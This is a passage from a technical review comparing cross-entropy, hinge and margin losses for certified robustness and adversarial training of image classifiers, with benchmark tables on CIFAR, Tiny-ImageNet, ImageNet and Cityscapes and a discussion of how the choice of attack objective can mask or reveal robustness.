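| Certificate regularisation to annealing, CIFAR-100, 9 networks | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| The same, Tiny-ImageNet, 7 networks | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Annealing added, BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | +0.7 | +0.8 | -0.7 | -2.0 |
| Annealing added, BRONet-L, CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | -0.5 |
| Annealing added, BRONet-L, CIFAR-100 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
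| Annealing added, BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Annealing added, LiResNet, ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 did not change on average, so only the Tiny-ImageNet results support the objection that certificate regularisation reduces clean accuracy. The declines at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a method that stops rewarding large margins, although the other datasets show gains at that radius. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less consistent at large perturbations.

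These ablations measure only clean and certified accuracy, so some of the gains could come from tighter certificates. BRONet-M trained with the new loss on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 108/255, but it classified 62.6% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. A gain of two or three points in certified accuracy could easily come from certifying more of the images that a network already classifies correctly under attack. Lai and colleagues report no attack results for the same network trained with cross-entropy.

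### Loss, architecture and data in the benchmark results

In the published CIFAR-10 results, much else has changed along with the loss. The 2021 Cayley network, which Brau and colleagues cite as using hinge loss, is named after the formula that makes its layers orthogonal. Prach and Lampert developed their offset loss for AOL ("almost orthogonal layer"), a 2022 design. *LipNeXt*, from January 2026, uses EMMA.

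| Network | Parameters | Loss | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | Hinge | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | Offset cross-entropy | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | EMMA | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet-L | 68 million | EMMA and annealing | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
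| LipNeXt | 64 million | EMMA | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | EMMA | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet-L | 68 million | EMMA and annealing | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | EMMA | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra data had the largest effect, so the 20-point gap between the first row and the last doesn't measure the advantage of EMMA over hinge loss. Adding 4 million generated images raised BRONet-L's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255, though Lai and colleagues also enlarged the training batches and dropped weight decay. When they tested seven types of layer in one architecture, with the same loss and generated data, the results at 36/255 differed by at most 1.9 points. Annealing added 0.4 points to BRONet-L at that radius.

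*LipNeXt* owes its gains to its architecture and size. It replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some of the features by one pixel, because a single-channel convolution that preserves all distances can only be a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Its optimiser updates the weight matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices. These changes make very large networks practical to train. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters gained 2.0 points at 36/255 but lost 2.6 points at 108/255.

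In the AOL row, the loss settings favour large radii, and the network has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 of those trained without generated images. The *LipNeXt* results on ImageNet show a similar trade-off within one architecture. With 2 billion parameters and a training radius 1.5 times the test radius, the version for 36/255 reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. The version for radius 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Clean accuracy differed by 16 points between the two target radii, far more than it did for any switch of loss in the ablations.

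On CIFAR-100, the best *LipNeXt* network had a certified accuracy of 44.1% at 36/255 without generated images and 55.2% with them. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 35.0% without generated images. The previous best ImageNet result at 36/255 was BRONet's 40.7%, from a network with 86 million parameters trained with 2 million generated images.

### Temperature in image segmentation

Temperature alone can also set the balance between accuracy and robustness in harder tasks. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, a high temperature gave a pixel accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without the Lipschitz constraint, but the predictions were too fragile for useful certificates. For their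 certified results, they used τ = 20 on Cityscapes and τ = 5 on two other datasets.

A single perturbation can flip a group of pixels only if its squared size is at least the sum of their squared certified radii, because it has to change all their scores at once. If every pixel has a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of size 0.1 can flip at most 100 of the about one million pixels in a Cityscapes image. Small score margins can therefore still give useful guarantees for the whole image, which may be why a fairly high τ works here.

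At ε = 0.1 the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8%, and each image took about 0.1 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, reached 83.1% on a sample of 100 images but needed about a minute for each. Massena and colleagues also tried HKR while choosing an architecture, but report only how the architectures compared. The team includes two of HKR's original proposers, Mathieu Serrurier and Franck Mamalet, yet it chose cross-entropy for the final networks. This suggests, though only indirectly, that HKR had no large advantage in this task.

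### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

Cross-entropy encourages calibration because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Hinge loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an input has label +1 with probability q, the expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of m for every q between 1/2 and 1. Inputs that are 60% and 99% likely to be positive therefore get the same score, and no later rescaling can separate them. HKR with α = 10 also gives a score of m for q between 1/2 and 11/12, but above 11/12 it gives the highest score the Lipschitz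 limit allows.

Offset cross-entropy is not proper either. With two classes, τ = 1 and an offset of 2, the expected loss for a label that is 90% likely is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of about 98%. A Lipschitz limit instead lowers confidence, because it keeps the scores small. At τ = 1, a score margin of 0.3 corresponds to a confidence of only 57%, even if the network is right far more often on such examples.

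The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the trained network's scores by a constant T chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. It does not change the predictions or the certified radii. Chiron and colleagues use the same constant to control training instead. In their method, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), they set aside 10% of the training data, compute the best T on it after every epoch and update the network's Lipschitz limit:

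L ← L/T.

If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the limit L tightens. With L = 40 and T = 1.25, the next limit is 32. An underconfident network gets a looser limit. Once L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, it is frozen, the held-out data is returned to the training set, and training continues for another 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final limits within 3% of each other.

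They compared LiST with fixed limits on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 architecture. The attack was AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, a larger radius than the one for certified accuracy:

| Network | Clean | Calibration error | Attacked, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
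| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial training, no constraint | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% | None |

Without an offset, LiST settled at L = 34.7, which is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at τ = 34.7. The result is well calibrated, but its certified accuracy is almost 28 points below that of the network with L = 4. (Another table in the same paper gives an even lower figure, 25.8%, for what appears to be the same setting.) Chiron and colleagues call the calibrated limit a "principled equilibrium" between accuracy and robustness, but acknowledge that it does not necessarily maximise certified robustness. L fell from 34.7 with 50,000 training images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000, in line with Béthune and colleagues' finding that the best temperature rises with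 dataset size.

An offset of 3 raised accuracy under attack by almost 10 points and certified accuracy by almost 29, but lowered clean accuracy by 10. The offset encourages overconfidence, which presumably leads LiST to a smaller L. The resulting network is close to the fixed network with L = 4 in both accuracy and robustness, so they differ mainly in calibration. Chiron and colleagues evaluated the fixed networks without temperature scaling, which might have reduced that difference while leaving the certified accuracy of 62.1% unchanged.

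## Experiments with adversarial training and attacks on ordinary networks

A network that gets its robustness from adversarial training alone has no useful certificate, but it often withstands known attacks better than a certified one, as it did in Chiron and colleagues' comparison. Adversarial training uses one loss to search for the worst perturbation and the same loss or a different one to update the weights. Researchers also run this kind of search after training to measure robustness, so a poor choice of loss for the search can make a weak defence look strong. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10, with an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

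### Why cross-entropy can weaken an attack

To raise the cross-entropy at τ = 1, an attack follows its gradient with respect to the input,

-(1 - p_y) ∇f_y + Σ p_j ∇f_j, summed over the other classes j,

where p is the probability the network gives to each class. If p_y is close to 1, every term is close to zero. In principle this doesn't matter for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, because they use only the sign of each component. But single-precision arithmetic rounds a rival's probability to zero once its score trails by about 100, and the sign is then zero too. A network can reach such a gap by inflating its scores, with its decision boundary exactly where it was. This is one form of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients are uninformative and not because the network is robust.

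Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Six versions of PGD that maximised cross-entropy all left its accuracy at 78.9%. When the same six attacks maximised the Carlini-Wagner loss instead, accuracy fell to between 40.2% and 42.3%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before attacking with cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, which confirms that the scale of the scores had weakened the cross-entropy attacks.

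The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score, which is the negative of the score margin. Its slope with respect to the margin is -1 everywhere, so the slope does not shrink on confident predictions. The loss still depends on the scale of the scores, and extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the Carlini-Wagner loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR is -(5 - 3)/(5 - 1) = -0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it.

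Across 43 defences against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the strongest standard version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy, compared with 50.4% and 50.5% with two margin losses, Carlini-Wagner and DLR. On individual networks, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points less effective than DLR and never more than 5 points more effective. For attacks limited by Euclidean distance, the choice of loss made little difference.

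AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from these findings, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other applies a variant of DLR to nine target classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy partly because it worked best on defences that add randomness. On 49 deterministic defences, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

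Evaluations with PGD alone can still greatly overestimate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with a fast, single-step attack had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training setups improved robustness under a simpler attack protocol but not under AutoAttack, although these differences were not statistically significant.

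AutoAttack results are not conclusive either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it. Even these are easy to get wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated.

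### When there are several rival classes

A second weakness of cross-entropy as an attack objective, unrelated to rounding, is that it can be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. With ten classes and τ = 1, it can be almost 2.30 for a correct prediction if all the probabilities are nearly equal, and as low as 0.69 for a wrong one if two classes share nearly all the probability. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may therefore leave the prediction correct even though another perturbation would change it.

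Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a linear example with three classes. At the point (x₁, x₂), the classes score -x₂, -x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, -1), so the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the classifier correctly predicts class 1. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack maximises | Perturbed input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
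|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, -0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1 |
| Highest other score minus true score | (0.57, -0.43) | 0.43, -0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3 |

Cross-entropy adds up the probabilities of both rival classes, so it favours moving straight up, which narrows the gap to both but closes neither. The margin objective uses one rival at a time, so it can favour moving diagonally, which makes less progress against class 2 but closes the gap to class 3.

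The failure depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all three scores leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but moves the maximum of cross-entropy to near (0.48, -0.36), where class 3 has the highest score, or to the mirror-image point, where class 2 does. Large scores make cross-entropy concentrate on the highest-scoring wrong class, as the margin objective does, but they also bring back the risk of vanishing gradients. With two classes, the gradients of the two objectives always point in the same direction, apart from rounding.

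Robey and colleagues turned the margin objective into an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). For each wrong class, BETA searches for the perturbation that maximizes that class's score minus the true class's, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If every search found its exact maximum, BETA would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but gradient steps aren't guaranteed to find these maxima in a deep network.

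On nine of the most robust networks then available, the accuracies measured with 30 steps of BETA differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA took about a fifth of the time on average. For the most robust network, accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's targeted component, also run for 30 steps, was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on all nine networks, so a margin objective aimed at one class at a time seems to matter more than the other details of BETA.

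Robey and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on the perturbations that BETA finds, while still using cross-entropy to update the weights. They tested each network with five attacks, not including the full AutoAttack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five, for the checkpoint with the best validation result and for the last one:

| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | Attacked, best checkpoint | Attacked, last checkpoint |
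|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With early stopping, ten-step BETA beat standard training by only 0.7 points under attack, which could be chance. At the last checkpoint it led by 4.7 points, because its accuracy hardly fell with further training. Robey and colleagues attribute the absence of robust overfitting to the margin objective. But BETA also runs a separate search for every wrong class, so training takes much more computation, and they did not test a cross-entropy attack with the same amount of computation.

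### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, applied a hinge loss to the input margin itself. For each correctly classified example, their objective is

max(0, d_max - input margin),

and misclassified examples get ordinary cross-entropy. The input margin of a deep network has no formula, but Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, moves the boundary away from the example. To find that point approximately, their algorithm runs PGD and then searches along the resulting direction for the place where the prediction changes. Examples whose margin already exceeds d_max drop out of this part of the loss.

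The first version of MMA lowered the negative score margin at the boundary point, but the gradient of this loss jumps whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. This made training unstable, so cross-entropy replaced it. In theory the change makes almost no difference, because MMA locates the boundary with a smoothed score margin, which is zero where the true class has a probability of exactly 1/2. At such a point, the cross-entropy gradient is half the gradient of the smoothed margin, so the two losses differ only in step size. MMA thus uses margins to choose examples and perturbations, and cross-entropy to update the weights. The final version also gives a third of the total loss weight to cross-entropy on unperturbed images.

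The argument for MMA is that standard adversarial training uses one perturbation size ε for every example, and when ε is larger than an example's input margin, lowering the loss at distance ε may not move the boundary away from the example. Measurements on 500 training images with Euclidean perturbations support this: 37.8% of the images had input margins below 0.05 after standard adversarial training at ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.

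For per-pixel attacks, the trade-offs looked like this:

| Training | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

MMA kept most of the first network's clean accuracy and much of the second's robustness at large radii. It was also less sensitive to its setting than standard adversarial training, which failed at ε = 24/255, with an accuracy of about 10%. Raising ε gradually during training fixed that failure.

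These evaluations used 320 PGD attacks per image, some of them transferred from other networks, and a gradient-free check on 100 images found nothing more. AutoAttack nevertheless reduced the MMA network's accuracy at 8/255 from 47.18% to 41.44%. In Croce and Hein's tests of this network, untargeted attacks left accuracy at about 50% whether they maximised cross-entropy or a margin loss (Carlini-Wagner or DLR). Accuracy fell to 41.74% under the targeted version of DLR, which attacks the rival classes one at a time.

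The lead of 0.7 points at 8/255 is therefore unproven, since nobody has published an AutoAttack result for the matching standard network. The much larger gain at 16/255 might hold under AutoAttack, but it was measured with the same PGD attacks. MMA's results for Euclidean perturbations were more reliable. At a radius of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 66.18% by only 0.09 points. That accuracy was still slightly below the 67.68% of a standard adversarially trained network that used early stopping and a different architecture.

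### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

In 2020 Pang and colleagues proposed a loss to replace cross-entropy. It fixes a centre for each class in the network's feature space, with the centres as far apart as possible, and minimises the squared distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. The loss is designed to separate classes widely, as hinge losses are, though it is not itself a hinge loss. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4% accuracy under attack without adversarial training and 55.0% with it.

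Croce and Hein's re-evaluation shows how far the choice of attack can distort a comparison of training losses. The TRADES row is for a nearly identical limit of 0.031:

| Network | Clean | Reported | Cross-entropy attack | Targeted DLR attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
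| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Centre loss with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| Centre loss alone | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The centre loss alone has no robustness, even though it looks by far the best defence in the table under the cross-entropy attack. That attack probably fails because scores based on squared distances to widely separated centres are very large, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With adversarial training added, the centre loss appears to beat standard training by 12 points under the cross-entropy attack, but it is slightly behind under AutoAttack. The last column shows no sign of the centre loss's supposed advantage, although it can't rank the losses precisely because the networks have different architectures.

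### MART and HAT

MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps cross-entropy and adds a margin term. On each perturbed image, part of the loss is

-log p_y - log(1 - the highest other probability).

If the true class has a probability of 0.5, cross-entropy is 0.69 however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The second term in MART's classification loss is 0.51 if one wrong class has a probability of 0.4, but only 0.11 if five wrong classes have 0.1 each, so it penalises a single likely wrong class more than several unlikely ones. MART also includes a term that keeps predictions on clean and perturbed images similar, with more weight on images for which the network gives the true class a low probability.

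In Robey and colleagues' experiment, MART's best checkpoint was only 1.2 points more accurate under attack than standard training, but 4.9 points less accurate on clean images. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin term from that of the rest of the method.

In 2022, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away in some directions than robustness requires, which lowers clean accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), extends each adversarial perturbation to twice its length and labels the result with the class that an ordinary network predicts for the perturbed image. This discourages the margin from growing much beyond the radius of interest. Like hinge loss, HAT limits the incentive to increase the margin, but it does so by adding training examples while keeping cross-entropy as the loss.

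*MemLoss* (2025) proposes reusing adversarial examples from earlier in training, and uses both methods as baselines on ResNet-18. Combined with TRADES, this reached 49.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest of the methods tested, while the combination with HAT had the best clean accuracy. That fits HAT's purpose, though the reused examples may also have contributed.

### The 2025 comparison of margin-maximising methods

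Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took apart two methods that add an input-margin term to cross-entropy. The simpler one is by Elsayed and colleagues, who apply a hinge loss to their linear estimate of the input margin. The more complex one is DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023. It differs in five ways:

- Training starts with a burn-in period of plain cross-entropy.
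- An exponential loss on correctly classified examples replaces the hinge, up to a target margin.
- FAB locates the nearest boundary point, which gives a better estimate of the margin.
- A smoothed decision boundary reduces the cost of that search.
- The weight updates use the actual gradient of the margin, whereas Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator of their estimate (how fast the gap between the two scores changes) as a constant to save computation.

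Brooks and colleagues added the first four changes to the simpler method in various combinations. All the networks were VGG-16s, a standard convolutional architecture, with up to 200 epochs of training after any burn-in and early stopping based on accuracy under PGD. They left out the weight averaging and the 10 million generated images that Xu and colleagues had used. For each method, they reported the network that did best against AutoAttack's cross-entropy component:

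| Method | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated margin with hinge loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
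| With FAB and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Only DyART withstood AutoAttack. The network with the highest accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 49.26%, classified almost nothing correctly under the full set of AutoAttack attacks. Brooks and colleagues conclude that a burn-in period and heavier penalties on small margins improve robustness. For the simpler method, their only evidence comes from the cross-entropy attack, so the AutoAttack results leave those conclusions unsupported.

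The jump to 49.26% came from raising the weight of the margin term to 1,000, not from the shape of the exponential loss. With the settings used, the slope of that loss is 1 at a margin of zero and still 0.83 at the target of 16/255, so it is nearly a hinge loss. At a weight of 25, it did no better than the hinge.

Score inflation probably explains the false robustness. Because the simpler method treats the denominator as a constant, its updates can only raise the gap between the scores. If the scores and their slopes then grow together, the estimated margin stays the same and the loss keeps increasing the gap. This growth can make the cross-entropy attack's gradient vanish without moving the decision boundary. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by rescaling the scores.

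They credit DyART's success to its more accurate margin gradients, the one change they did not add to the simpler method. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they never removed that component from DyART. The settings also mattered. The DyART network with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, had only 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack. The study did not include standard adversarial training on the same architecture, so it can't show whether a margin term is better than cross-entropy on perturbed images. In Croce and Hein's tests, an earlier ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training had 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% under AutoAttack, though the difference in architecture limits the comparison.

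### The loss in leading recipes

The most robust network in Robey and colleagues' evaluation came from Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 recipe, which combines TRADES with many generated images. TRADES trains on cross-entropy for clean images plus a penalty on the difference between the predicted probabilities for clean and perturbed images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) explains that TRADES splits the robust error into the ordinary error and the share of correctly classified examples that lie too close to the decision boundary. For the TRADES network in the table above, these are 15.1% and 31.8%. The second part directly concerns the input margin, but the penalty used as its surrogate compares probabilities and sets no margin target.

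Most other variants change other parts of the training. Jin and colleagues add a penalty on correlated weights. The earlier methods they list match the scores of clean and perturbed images, soften the labels, add generated data or perturb the weights during training. They list no method that uses a hinge loss on the scores. The smooth comp-sum losses that outperformed TRADES in Zhong's experiments also belong to the cross-entropy family.

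No recent study appears to compare cross-entropy and hinge loss in the weight update, with the rest of the adversarial training recipe fixed, and test both networks with AutoAttack. BETA changes the loss in the attack, MMA changes the perturbation sizes, and MART and DyART add margin terms to cross-entropy along with other components.
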